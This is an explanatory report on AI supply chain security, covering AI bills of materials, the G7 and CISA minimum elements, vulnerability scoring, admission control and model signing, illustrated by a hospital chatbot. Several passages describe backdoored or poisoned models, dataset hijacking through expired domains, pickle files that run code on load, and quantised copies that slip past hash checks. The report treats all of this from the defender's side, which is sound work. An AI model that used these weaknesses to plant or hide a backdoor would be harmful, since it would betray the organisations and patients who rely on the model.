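# Visibility and Automated Response in AI Supply Chain Security

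## What an AI supply chain is and how cyber defence watches one

An AI supply chain is all the code, models, data, services and infrastructure from outside suppliers that an AI system depends on. Most organisations that build such a system download libraries and trained models, rent computing power and send requests to models that another company runs, so a fault or an attack at one supplier can reach every customer downstream. Ordinary software has the same weakness, and over about 25 years security teams have built tools to list the components in a product, rank their known flaws and respond to attacks.

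Standards bodies and researchers are now extending those tools to AI. Their frameworks aim for visibility, which means knowing which components a system contains, where they came from and which are running now. The frameworks also assign a risk score to each component or system and let software carry out some of the response, such as cutting a suspect program off from the network or sending its traffic to a clean substitute.

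### The parts of one AI service

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that commissions a chatbot to advise its doctors. A single question from a doctor would pass through most of the parts such a service usually has.

The question first reaches the application, which the hospital's contractor built largely from libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain. A filter checks the text for private data and for attempts to hijack the model. The application then searches the hospital's documents for relevant passages, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, and an index, which places passages of similar meaning close together. It sends the question and the passages in one request to a model gateway, software that passes requests to one of several AI models.

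One of those models may run at an outside company and answer over the internet. Another may run on servers that the hospital rents, in which case the hospital holds the model's weights, a file of millions or billions of numbers produced by training on datasets. An adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights, may tune this model to medical language. The adapter works reliably only with the exact base model it was trained on. To answer, the model may also call tools, such as a lookup in the admissions records. All of this depends on hosting, which includes cloud machines, graphics processors and their drivers, and containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs to run.

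Such a service depends on a large amount of code. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every function from data collection to serving. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects, nearly four more come from packages that the operator never selected. A hospital chatbot would need only some of this code, since the stack also covers training. But the count leaves out anything that package managers do not track, such as graphics drivers that load at run time.

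In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, sorts the parts of the supply chain into four dimensions: data, model, application and infrastructure. Sheh and Geappen use nearly the same four, with "programs" in place of applications, but they count every entity that influences the system's final output, including companies that host models, service providers and people who only compile data. Each component then has a set of roles, and one organisation can fill several of them.

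| Component | Examples in the hospital's service | Roles in Sheh and Geappen's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training datasets, hospital documents, live records | Users, aggregators, hosts, creators |
| Models | Base weights, adapter, embedding model | Users, hosts, creators |
| Programs | Application, libraries, gateway | Users, hosts, integrators, developers |
| Infrastructure | Cloud machines, processors, drivers | Users, hosts, integrators, developers |

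The roles matter because an attacker can target one that a plain parts list leaves out. Many large image datasets are only lists of links, published by an aggregator, to pictures on thousands of websites that other people own. If one of those web domains expires, an attacker can register it and put up different pictures, and whoever downloads the dataset next will train on them. An inventory that records only the dataset's name and version would not reveal the change, because the list of links stays the same.

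Other authors divide the supply chain differently. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, separate the run-time environment from the hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with seven partner agencies, gives third-party services their own category, which is useful when a customer rents a model and never holds its files. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, map organisations, while the others map parts. They extracted relationships among about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 public documents, with the densest coverage around the 36 model providers from which they started the search. Such a map can show that many firms depend on one supplier, but it doesn't show which version of a library the hospital is running at a given moment, which is information the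 frameworks for automated response need.

### List, score, act, check

The frameworks rest on a loop of four steps, and the output of each step is the input of the next.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| List | Build files, model registries, suppliers' documents, observations of running machines | An inventory of components with their versions, origins and dependencies |
| Score | The inventory, outside knowledge of flaws and attacks, and the exposure of each system | A ranking of what to deal with first |
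| Act | The ranking, and written rules on what software may do without a person | A changed system and a record of the change |
| Check | The changed system, its logs and test results | A verdict on whether the action worked, and corrections to the inventory |

US federal agencies already have to do a version of this for ordinary software. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued in June 2026 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), requires them to identify and tag the machines they manage and those the public internet can reach, rank the flaws in them, and fix the most dangerous by set deadlines. In certain cases they must also find out whether an intruder got in before the fix, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

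### Tools for listing

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. The US government published its first minimum contents for an SBOM in July 2021, and CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced them. The two dominant file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and training datasets. An SBOM with these additions is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). When somebody announces a flaw in a component, the hospital can search its lists and find out in minutes whether it has that component, although a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the lists are complete.

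An attestation is a signed statement, verifiable by software, about how a component was made or checked. While an SBOM lists what a component contains, an attestation can record that a particular build server compiled a file from particular source code. The approach comes partly from in-toto, a system presented by academic researchers in 2019 that produces a signed record for each step of a build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now a Linux Foundation project, adds graded levels of assurance.

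### Tools for scoring

A CVE is the public identifier of one known software vulnerability. Before CVEs existed, two security products could report the same flaw under different names. According to the CVE Program's *History*, David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, proposed a common list in January 1999, and it opened to the public that September with 321 entries. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports that more than 400 organisations in 40 countries were issuing CVE records by October 2024.

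Matching an SBOM against the CVE list tends to produce far more hits than anyone can fix, and many are harmless in context. For example, a product may include a library with a flawed function but never call that function. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) lets the maker state in machine-readable form whether a product is affected by a given known vulnerability. It grew out of the same US government effort that produced the first SBOM guidance. VEX saves the customer work only to the extent that they trust whoever wrote the statement.

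The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. According to CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, work on EPSS began in 2019, when researchers were criticising the older severity scores, which rate how bad a flaw could be in theory. The SANS Internet Storm Center says the estimate comes from a machine-learning model that uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores. In GitHub's (2024) example, a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which is higher than the chance for 95% of other vulnerabilities. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, announced version 5 for 15 June 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and reported a 23% improvement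 over the previous model.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, whereas EPSS forecasts exploitation. CISA set up the catalogue in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch everything on it, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports. The 2026 directive revoked that order but kept the catalogue as one of four criteria. The other three, in ExecutiveGov's summary, are whether the public can reach the machine, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain.

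EPSS and KEV both describe what attackers do in general. Neither includes information about the hospital, where a low-scoring flaw might be on the only server that holds patient records. The directive therefore adds exposure to its ranking. For the same reason, a framework that scores AI components needs the inventory as well as the public lists.

### Tools for acting and checking

Admission control is a check that refuses to start a workload (a running program together with the resources it uses) unless its components meet a written policy. The form discussed here comes from Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run containers. A policy might require a valid attestation for every container, or forbid any component with a flaw in the KEV catalogue. The check happens only when a workload starts, so it doesn't stop a component that is found to be malicious afterwards.

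The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. It relies mainly on two kinds of system. Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from many machines and correlates them, so that an odd login and a large download ten minutes later show up as one event. Analysts at the research firm Gartner coined the name in 2005, when products for storing logs were merging with products for watching events live. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), a Gartner term from the following decade, automatically runs prepared response steps across several security products.

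A playbook is the prepared sequence of steps for one type of incident. The steps could include, for example, blocking the account, revoking its keys, saving a copy of the machine for investigators and calling the engineer on duty. Before SOAR could execute playbooks, response teams wrote them as checklists for people. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends separate playbooks for model tampering. In an AI service, the two most drastic steps are isolation, which cuts a suspect workload off from networks, credentials and data, and rerouting, which sends its traffic to another model, version, host or supplier.

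After either one, the SIEM's logs can confirm that the traffic stopped or moved, but ordinary logs contain little about whether the replacement model gives sound answers.

### Why AI parts are harder to watch

Almost everything above depends on being able to examine a component and on that component staying the same until somebody installs a new version. AI components often meet neither condition.

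Take examination first. An engineer who suspects a library can open it, compare it with last week's release and find the line that sends passwords to a stranger. Weights don't allow this. A backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave while it otherwise performs normally, consists of somewhat different numbers among billions of others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such changes can be hard to detect before testing. (Some model file formats can also carry ordinary malicious code, and scanners can look for that part.)

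An independent party can also check conventional software for tampering by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the two files' hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. If the build is reproducible, a mismatch reveals tampering. AI training, however, doesn't repeat exactly, because processors finish their work in varying order and rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. A hash can show that a model file is unchanged since its publisher released it, but not how the publisher made it.

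Attestation is also weakened. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with valid signed statements. Repeating the training on clean machines wouldn't prove tampering, because the result would differ even without an attack. Their most practical proposal is to use hashes to verify the steps that repeat exactly, such as data preparation and format conversion, and to use attestation only for the training run. That would shrink the part that can't be verified, but the hospital would still have to test how a model behaves, since admission control can enforce only that the approved file is the one running.

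The other assumption fails when the model runs at a supplier. The supplier can replace the model, or change the software around it, without changing any of the customer's own files. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Some suppliers sell dated versions that a customer can keep using until the supplier retires them. After that, the hospital can roll back its own prompts and filters, but not the model it tuned them for.

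This makes the listing step especially awkward, because there is no installation to prompt anyone to update the inventory. CISA notes a related difficulty with cloud software generally, which changes so often that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. A dashboard of response times and error rates also won't show that a model has got worse, because the model still returns fluent answers at normal speed. Cesarano and Monperrus want each answer tagged with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filters used to produce it, along with statistical monitoring for drift in the answers. As of April 2026, they found neither in mainstream serving software.

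The hospital's own contractor can cause the same problem. Sheh and Geappen imagine that the chatbot normally uses a medical model and silently switches to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. They say the chatbot must show the doctors when it is running without the medical model. Rerouting for security needs the same rule, because a gateway that moves the doctors to a clean but less specialised model may protect the patient records but make the advice worse.

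## The G7 and CISA lists of what an AI inventory should contain

Defenders can search an inventory only for the facts it records. The US government has recommended a minimum set of facts for ordinary software since 2021. The nearest equivalent for AI is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It came out on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

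Germany's BSI, Italy's ACN, France's ANSSI, Canada's CSE, Japan's NCO, the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published it with the European Commission. BSI and ACN led the work, and BSI hosts the text on its website. Between August 2025 and February 2026, experts from the agencies developed the specific fields from an earlier outline, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

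The guidance states that its elements "are not mandatory" and that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. The French agency ANSSI expects revisions as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The current version has 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What the fields describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory document itself (author, version, signature, date, tool), plus how components depend on each other |
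| System | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, producer, data flow and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, file hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware list if one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, a security contact file and links to vulnerability databases |
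| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics such as robustness, and operating figures such as uptime |

The group also considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help a responder judge how bad a compromise could get. It left the field out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules.

### The fields that matter in an incident

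Many of the 50 fields are mainly useful to a buyer or an auditor, and someone responding to an attack would start with about six of them.

| Field | Question it lets a defender answer | What can spoil the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Do we have the model named in this warning? | One model can have several identifiers |
| Hash value | Is the file on this server exactly the one in the warning? | The customer can't compute it for a model that runs at a supplier |
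| Lineage | Which of our other models descend from the bad one? | Suppliers often keep it secret |
| Producer | Who can confirm the problem and provide a fix? | The field may name several companies |
| Data flow | What could this system read or send, and which connections should we cut? | It describes the design, and actual traffic may differ |
| Dependency relationship | Which larger systems contain this component? | Someone may have stopped listing too early |

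The identifier and the hash partly compensate for each other's gaps. A search by identifier finds models with the right label, and a search by hash finds exact copies under any label, but both can miss an altered copy. Cesarano and Monperrus point to quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The quantised file has a different hash, but operators often still call it by the original name. A backdoor could survive quantisation, and a search for the original model's hash would miss the quantised copy.

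Lineage closes that gap if software can read it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts lineage inside the "Model description" field, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. A person can pick the parent model out of a paragraph like that, but a program going through thousands of entries can't do so reliably. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes giving lineage its own field and separating a model's origin (who trained it) from its supplier (where the customer got it). Recording both origin and supplier helps the customer contact the right party in an incident, which is the download site's operator if an intruder has replaced a file there and the developer if the flaw came from training.

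The data flow field covers sources and destinations, connections to outside services, and the protocols that AI agents use to communicate with each other. Responders can use it as an initial guide to what to disconnect. To learn what the system was doing during an incident, they need evidence from the running system.

### The general list underneath

The G7 fields add to the minimum elements for all software, which CISA and 17 partner agencies updated on 29 July 2026, eleven weeks after the AI guidance. The updated list has 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021.

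Three of the new fields give a component's hash value, the algorithm that produced the hash, and the component's licence. The other seven describe the SBOM document: the author's signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool, the version of the SBOM, and the "generation context". The last records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, because a list drawn from source code can differ from one drawn from the finished program. The G7 metadata cluster has the same seven fields. CISA added no AI-specific fields in July and refers readers to the G7 text for them, so a full AI inventory needs both lists.

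Two rule changes matter as much as the fields themselves. The new edition covers every component, including indirect dependencies, while the 2021 edition covered only top-level ones. If a flaw is announced in a component that the SBOM doesn't list, a customer should then be able to conclude that the product isn't affected. The SBOM's author must also state whether each missing fact is unknown to them or withheld. A hospital that finds the lineage field blank would investigate if the lineage is unknown and press the supplier if it is withheld.

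In the EU, part of this is becoming law. According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM for every product with digital elements that they place on the EU market. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format, and the manufacturer must keep it up to date and use it when handling vulnerabilities. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027 (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026.

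The legal duty is narrower than CISA's list and requires only top-level dependencies. The manufacturer has to show the SBOM to market authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it, so customers may never see it. ENISA's summary of the duty contains nothing specific to models or datasets. The EU's AI Act calls for documentation of training data and software components but, as Friedman and Leiserson note, doesn't require an AIBOM.

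Both lists leave the layout of the file to two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, which were developed through open international processes. CycloneDX comes from the software security foundation OWASP and is a standard of the industry body Ecma International. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, compatible format, and it dropped a third, SWID tags, because too few tools supported it. CycloneDX and SPDX arrange their AI fields differently, and neither requires users to fill them in.

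### A sample entry, and a base model that its maker withdraws

Suppose the hospital's contractor has further trained Alder Labs' general model, alder-base 2.0, on medical text. A short entry for the resulting model, with fictional names and values, could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | clinic-chat 1.3 |
| Model identifier | pkg:generic/hospital/clinic-chat@1.3 |
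| Producer | The contractor (fine-tuning), Alder Labs (base model) |
| Hash value and algorithm | 9f2c…e71a, SHA-256 |
| Lineage | Full fine-tune of alder-base 2.0, hash 41b7…0c9d |
| Dataset provenance | 40,000 anonymised notes from the hospital; Alder Labs withholds the base model's training data |
| Model licence | Alder Labs community licence |
| Data flow | Gateway to model and back, no outside connections |
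| Dependency relationship | Included in the doctors' chatbot; derived from alder-base 2.0 |

One morning Alder Labs announces that it has found a backdoor in alder-base 2.0 and withdraws the model. The hospital runs six services that use a language model.

| Service | Model it runs | Recorded parent of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Night-shift summaries | alder-base 2.0 | None |
| Doctors' chatbot | clinic-chat 1.3 | alder-base 2.0 |
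| Ward tablets | A quantised copy of clinic-chat 1.3 | clinic-chat 1.3 |
| Discharge letters | letter-writer 0.9, trained to imitate clinic-chat | clinic-chat 1.3 |
| Billing codes | code-tagger 2.1 | Unknown |
| Appointment line | A model that an outside company runs | Withheld |

The security team searches the running models for the withdrawn model's identifier and hash, and finds only the night-shift summaries. It then searches for models whose recorded parent is alder-base 2.0, and finds clinic-chat. Searching for models whose parent is clinic-chat adds the quantised copy and letter-writer. The team repeats the search on each new result until it finds no more models, then looks up which services contain any of the models it found.

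This finds four affected services where the plain search found one. The team can't clear the billing codes or the appointment line until it has traced code-tagger's history itself and learned about the other model from the outside company. For the four affected services, the search shows only that their models descend from the backdoored one. The team still has to test whether the backdoor survived the extra training, because listing a part doesn't show that it is safe.

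The example also shows a small mismatch between the two lists. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate. The contractor retrained all of clinic-chat's weights, so clinic-chat runs without the original alder-base file, and on a literal reading CISA's definition doesn't cover the link between them. The G7 definition does, because it includes components "largely derived" from others. An inventory that followed only CISA's general list could therefore omit the link that is most important for this search.

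In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended retiring the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate retiring them because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

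### What a complete list would still miss

Cesarano and Monperrus object that many of the relationships that keep an AI service working appear in no inventory or other list. When an ordinary program needs a certain version of a library, its package file declares this and the installer enforces it. AI services also have dependencies that are not declared anywhere, which Cesarano and Monperrus call undeclared couplings. For example, an adapter depends on its exact base model, and a search index depends on the embedding model that built it. If the contractor upgrades the embedding model and forgets to rebuild the index, the chatbot keeps answering with no error message but uses less relevant passages. A prompt may also rely on the model replying in a particular layout, and a later step in the program fails if the layout changes.

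The G7 fields capture some of this. The adapter's base model fits under lineage. An operator could stretch the dataset dependency field to cover the index, but that field lists the software used to create a dataset, and the guidance's examples are labelling and filtering tools. The guidance has no dedicated field for prompts. Recording a coupling also offers no protection unless a tool checks it before each change.

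Models that run at a supplier are harder still to inventory, because the supplier can replace a model without notice and make the customer's entry wrong. The G7 list has fields for the model's version and the date of its last update, but the customer has to trust the supplier for both because it doesn't have the model file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that customers negotiate contracts that fix the version and require cryptographic proof of which model the supplier is serving. A hospital probably lacks the bargaining power to get those terms from a large AI company.

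A list for the two authors' reference stack would have to cover more than the 11,508 packages they counted, because they didn't trace indirect dependencies for components in C and C++. The stack's 48 projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and 51 million of those belong to the shared layer of containers, build systems and monitoring. So most of the code that the operator chose directly is ordinary infrastructure, for which ordinary SBOM tools already work.

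Cesarano and Monperrus sort the weaknesses into four gaps, and an inventory helps with them unequally:

- **Verifiability.** An outsider can't confirm how a producer made a model, and the hash in an inventory doesn't change that.
- **Versioning.** Operators can't fix the whole combination of model, prompt, index and filters and later restore it. An inventory can record most of the combination, but the authors want something closer to a lockfile, the file that makes an installer reproduce the exact same set of packages each time.
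- **Observability.** When answers get worse, normal monitoring doesn't reveal which part changed. A static list can narrow down the suspects only if somebody updated it at every change.
- **Traceability.** Nobody can list all the ancestors and descendants of a model. This is where the inventory contributes most.

The authors are still sceptical about traceability. They object that AIBOMs describe single items without joining them into a graph, and that existing attestation systems assume one parent and a repeatable process, whereas a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. The first objection seems too strong for an organisation that fills in the G7 dependency and lineage fields for all its own models, as the hospital search shows. It does hold between companies, because commercial suppliers have reasons to keep lineage secret. Friedman and Leiserson also note that many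 of the largest model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information is missing for the models that people use most. Even so, Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have each gap recorded openly, partly to put pressure on suppliers.

Those two authors also argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum standard because it is explicitly non-mandatory. That is not very convincing, since CISA also states that its general list creates no new requirements, yet buyers and regulators have used the 2021 edition as a baseline. Their complaint about vague fields is more convincing. An entry for "security controls" could run to one line or a hundred pages, so a customer who put the G7 list into a contract would have trouble proving that a supplier had failed to comply.

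The usual reply to all these objections is that an inventory was always meant to be used with other tools. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself and calls for connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA likewise describes an SBOM as data that other tools turn into decisions.

The strength of this reply depends on what those tools can do with the data. VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* calls AI inventories "forensics, not firewalls", useful for finding out who downloaded a bad model but almost useless for prevention. A test from November 2026 suggests this is too pessimistic. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) brought a model and its CycloneDX inventory into an isolated cluster as one signed file. The cluster's admission control read the inventory and blocked the model because of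 its licence, even though the model was properly signed. The same mechanism could in principle block any model derived from a withdrawn one. However, this was one practitioner's test of one rule, and a licence is among the easier facts to record. Neither the rule nor the inventory would stop a malicious model that nobody has reported yet.

### How many organisations keep and use such lists

Many adoption figures come from companies that sell SBOM tools. ENISA, which doesn't sell them, surveyed organisations about ordinary SBOMs at the end of 2025 and received 334 responses.

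| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have started adopting SBOMs | 78% |
| Of all respondents: still in a pilot or limited phase | 44% |
| Of all respondents: have a mature, fully automated process | 9% |
| Have closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them | 7% |
| Never receive an SBOM with software they buy | 39% |
| Always receive one | 2% |
| Make SBOMs mandatory in supplier contracts | 10% |

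The sample probably overstates how many companies have started. About 65% of the respondents were large enterprises, and more than 80% were companies that the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects, so they had more reason than most to start. CycloneDX was the most common format at 44%, followed by SPDX at 29%, and the rest had a proprietary format or no standard one.

For automated response, the worrying gap is between producing SBOMs and using them. Some 74% had at least partly automated the generation of SBOMs, but only 51% had done the same for vulnerability handling based on them. One reason is that 58% found it quite or extremely difficult to match the components in an SBOM with the right vulnerability records. Many companies seem to produce SBOMs for the regulator, while their security teams seldom use them.

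Friedman and Leiserson call the practical use of AIBOMs nascent, though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. The ten practitioners interviewed for *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) described the tracing of AI components as ad hoc and insufficient, but the researchers recruited them in 2022 and 2023, before most of the current tools existed.

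Data from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, gives a better measure of what an AIBOM would contain today. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records for 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source OWASP tool to put the information available on each model's page into a CycloneDX file, and they left missing information blank.

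Every file had the required structure, but the required fields are only the minimum that CycloneDX needs to identify a model. The fields specific to AI, including limitations, safety risks and meaningful descriptions, were weak or absent. The selection covers about the most downloaded 3% of models on the site, and the rest are probably worse documented.

Tools that work inside the training process can recover some of what publishers leave out. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), Erfan and colleagues report that their system writes a signed inventory during training, recording the datasets, software environment and hashes. *AIGen* (2026) describes another tool, which takes structured facts from the systems that manage training and has a language model write the descriptive parts. In a first trial on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on the structured fields but weaker on free text, where the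 G7 layout puts lineage.

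## The Johns Hopkins pilots that moved from inventories to tests

Even with a complete inventory, the hospital's security team would still have to test four services. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) met the same problem after building an inventory format. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) describes their three pilot projects. Smurf was an AIBOM, OPAL tried Smurf on a working platform, and AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) replaced most of the form-filling with automated scans of the model.

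### Why the first two pilots disappointed their authors

Smurf combined what developers usually publish about models and datasets with details that matter for security, such as where the data came from. Its schema has 61 fields in ten categories, which cover the model's purpose and architecture, its training and test data, how that data is processed, how well the model performs, which tools its developers used, where it runs, ethical concerns and the limits of safe use. The schema has fields for an architecture diagram and estimated emissions, but none for a file's hash or signature.

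The Johns Hopkins team was unhappy with the result. Many entries only repeated publishers' statements, which outsiders couldn't verify. People had to fill in the form by hand, which would be unsustainable for a large number of models. Worst of all, even a complete document didn't show whether the model was secure.

OPAL (On-Premise APL Large Language Models) is the laboratory's internal platform for generative AI. The team tried the AIBOM there and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the questions were about facts that were unpublished or unverified. Some applied only to a developer, who controls the training data, and others only to a deployer, who runs and patches the servers, so the team recommended a separate set of questions for each.

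They also wanted every answer to include its source and a confidence level, with "Undisclosed by publisher" as an acceptable entry. Each question would correspond to an attack. For example, a question about a dataset's origin would address data poisoning, and one about hashes would address tampering. Machine-readable files, such as a list of installed packages, would replace prose.

These changes would have improved the questionnaire, but the authors' more basic objection is that a list of ingredients can't show how the ingredients interact to create a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The paper offers lessons from the two pilots but no measurements, such as the hours spent per model or the share of fields left blank, so it is hard to judge how badly the manual approach failed.

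### What AIRS checks

AIRS starts from the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on the ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary systems. It keeps only the techniques that a defender can look for in a model's own files or behaviour. This leaves 22 threats, including poisoned training data, silent edits to the weights, and code that gives an attacker remote control when the model loads. The framework defines 41 fields, most of which hold evidence that a program can collect.

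| Category | Fields | Mandatory | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 5 | Version, licence, a hash for every file, signatures |
| Packaging and serialization safety | 10 | 3 | Loader policy, scan for unsafe formats, record of blocked files |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | 0 | Base model, quantisation, hashes of adapters |
| Runtime probes | 8 | 0 | Tests for contamination, backdoors, jailbreaks and leaks of personal data |
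| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | 0 | Benchmark results, cutoff date of the training data |

All eight mandatory AIRS fields concern names, licences, hashes and safe loading. A model could therefore meet these requirements without anyone testing how it behaves. The paper compares 26 of the fields with the two SBOM formats and finds no place in either for loader rules or probe results, so for now that evidence has to be attached separately.

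### The loader policy and the GPT-OSS-20B test

A loader is the code that reads a model file into memory, which can be dangerous with some formats. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs any command as soon as the file is loaded. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Google's Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) advise against pickle and recommend safetensors, a format that stores the model's numbers without executable code. They warn that files from the PyTorch framework can contain pickle and that TensorFlow's SavedModel format can also run arbitrary code.

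A loader policy enforces this advice in software. The AIRS policy accepts safetensors and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and rejects pickle. ONNX files can call custom operations, so AIRS has a separate scan for those.

For their proof of concept, Nathanson and colleagues ran the workflow on a version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B that stores each weight in four bits. Large models come split into several weight files, so the loader looked at each file's format, computed its SHA-256 hash, compared the hash with the expected value and wrote the outcome into a signed record.

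| File | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Original weight file in safetensors format | Passed, hash matched |
| File in PyTorch's pickle-based format | Blocked because of its format |
| Weight file with one byte altered | Failed, hash did not match |

Both refusals were predictable, because the policy bans the format and changing a single byte completely changes a SHA-256 hash. But the test shows that the pieces work together and leave a record that other software could act on, for instance by refusing to start the service. The paper doesn't report how many harmless models such a policy would reject, which an organisation would also want to know.

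### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one used to compute the expected hash. The match is only as trustworthy as whoever computed that hash. An intruder who can replace a model on a download site can often also replace the hash listed beside it, so that the two still match.

Model signing deals with this by having the publisher sign the list of hashes, so the intruder would also need the publisher's signing identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a signing tool that works with any model format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full version in April 2025. Developers can sign through Sigstore, a free public service that keeps a public log of signatures. Its keys expire shortly after signing, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. NVIDIA's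 *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

A signature protects only those who check it, and Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking at the point of use remains manual. In the usual set-up, Kubernetes also approves a workload before the workload downloads its model, so admission control can inspect the model's address in the workload's settings but not the file itself.

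Kliukovkin proposes checking files inside the component that downloads them. The operator would put the expected hash in the service's settings, require a signature from an approved publisher, or both. In his measurements, hashing the file during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas hashing it in a second pass afterwards added up to 53%. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. At the time of the paper, the design was still a proposal to the developers of KServe, a widely used platform for running models.

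Another weak point is that the signed file is often not the one people run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined popular Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a format commonly used to run quantised models on personal machines. The original developer may sign the full-precision weights, but somebody else usually does the quantising. That person could insert a backdoor and sign the altered file, and the signature would still be valid.

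An outsider could catch this by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes, but none of the 198 repositories recorded enough about the software environment to do so from the record alone. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Quantisation, unlike training, can therefore be repeatable, and the remaining obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping.

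*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers often leave small files, such as prompt templates and metadata, outside the signature, where an attacker can change them and alter the model's behaviour. It therefore recommends signing the entire release. The mandatory hash list in AIRS partly meets this recommendation, since it covers configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) as well as the weights.

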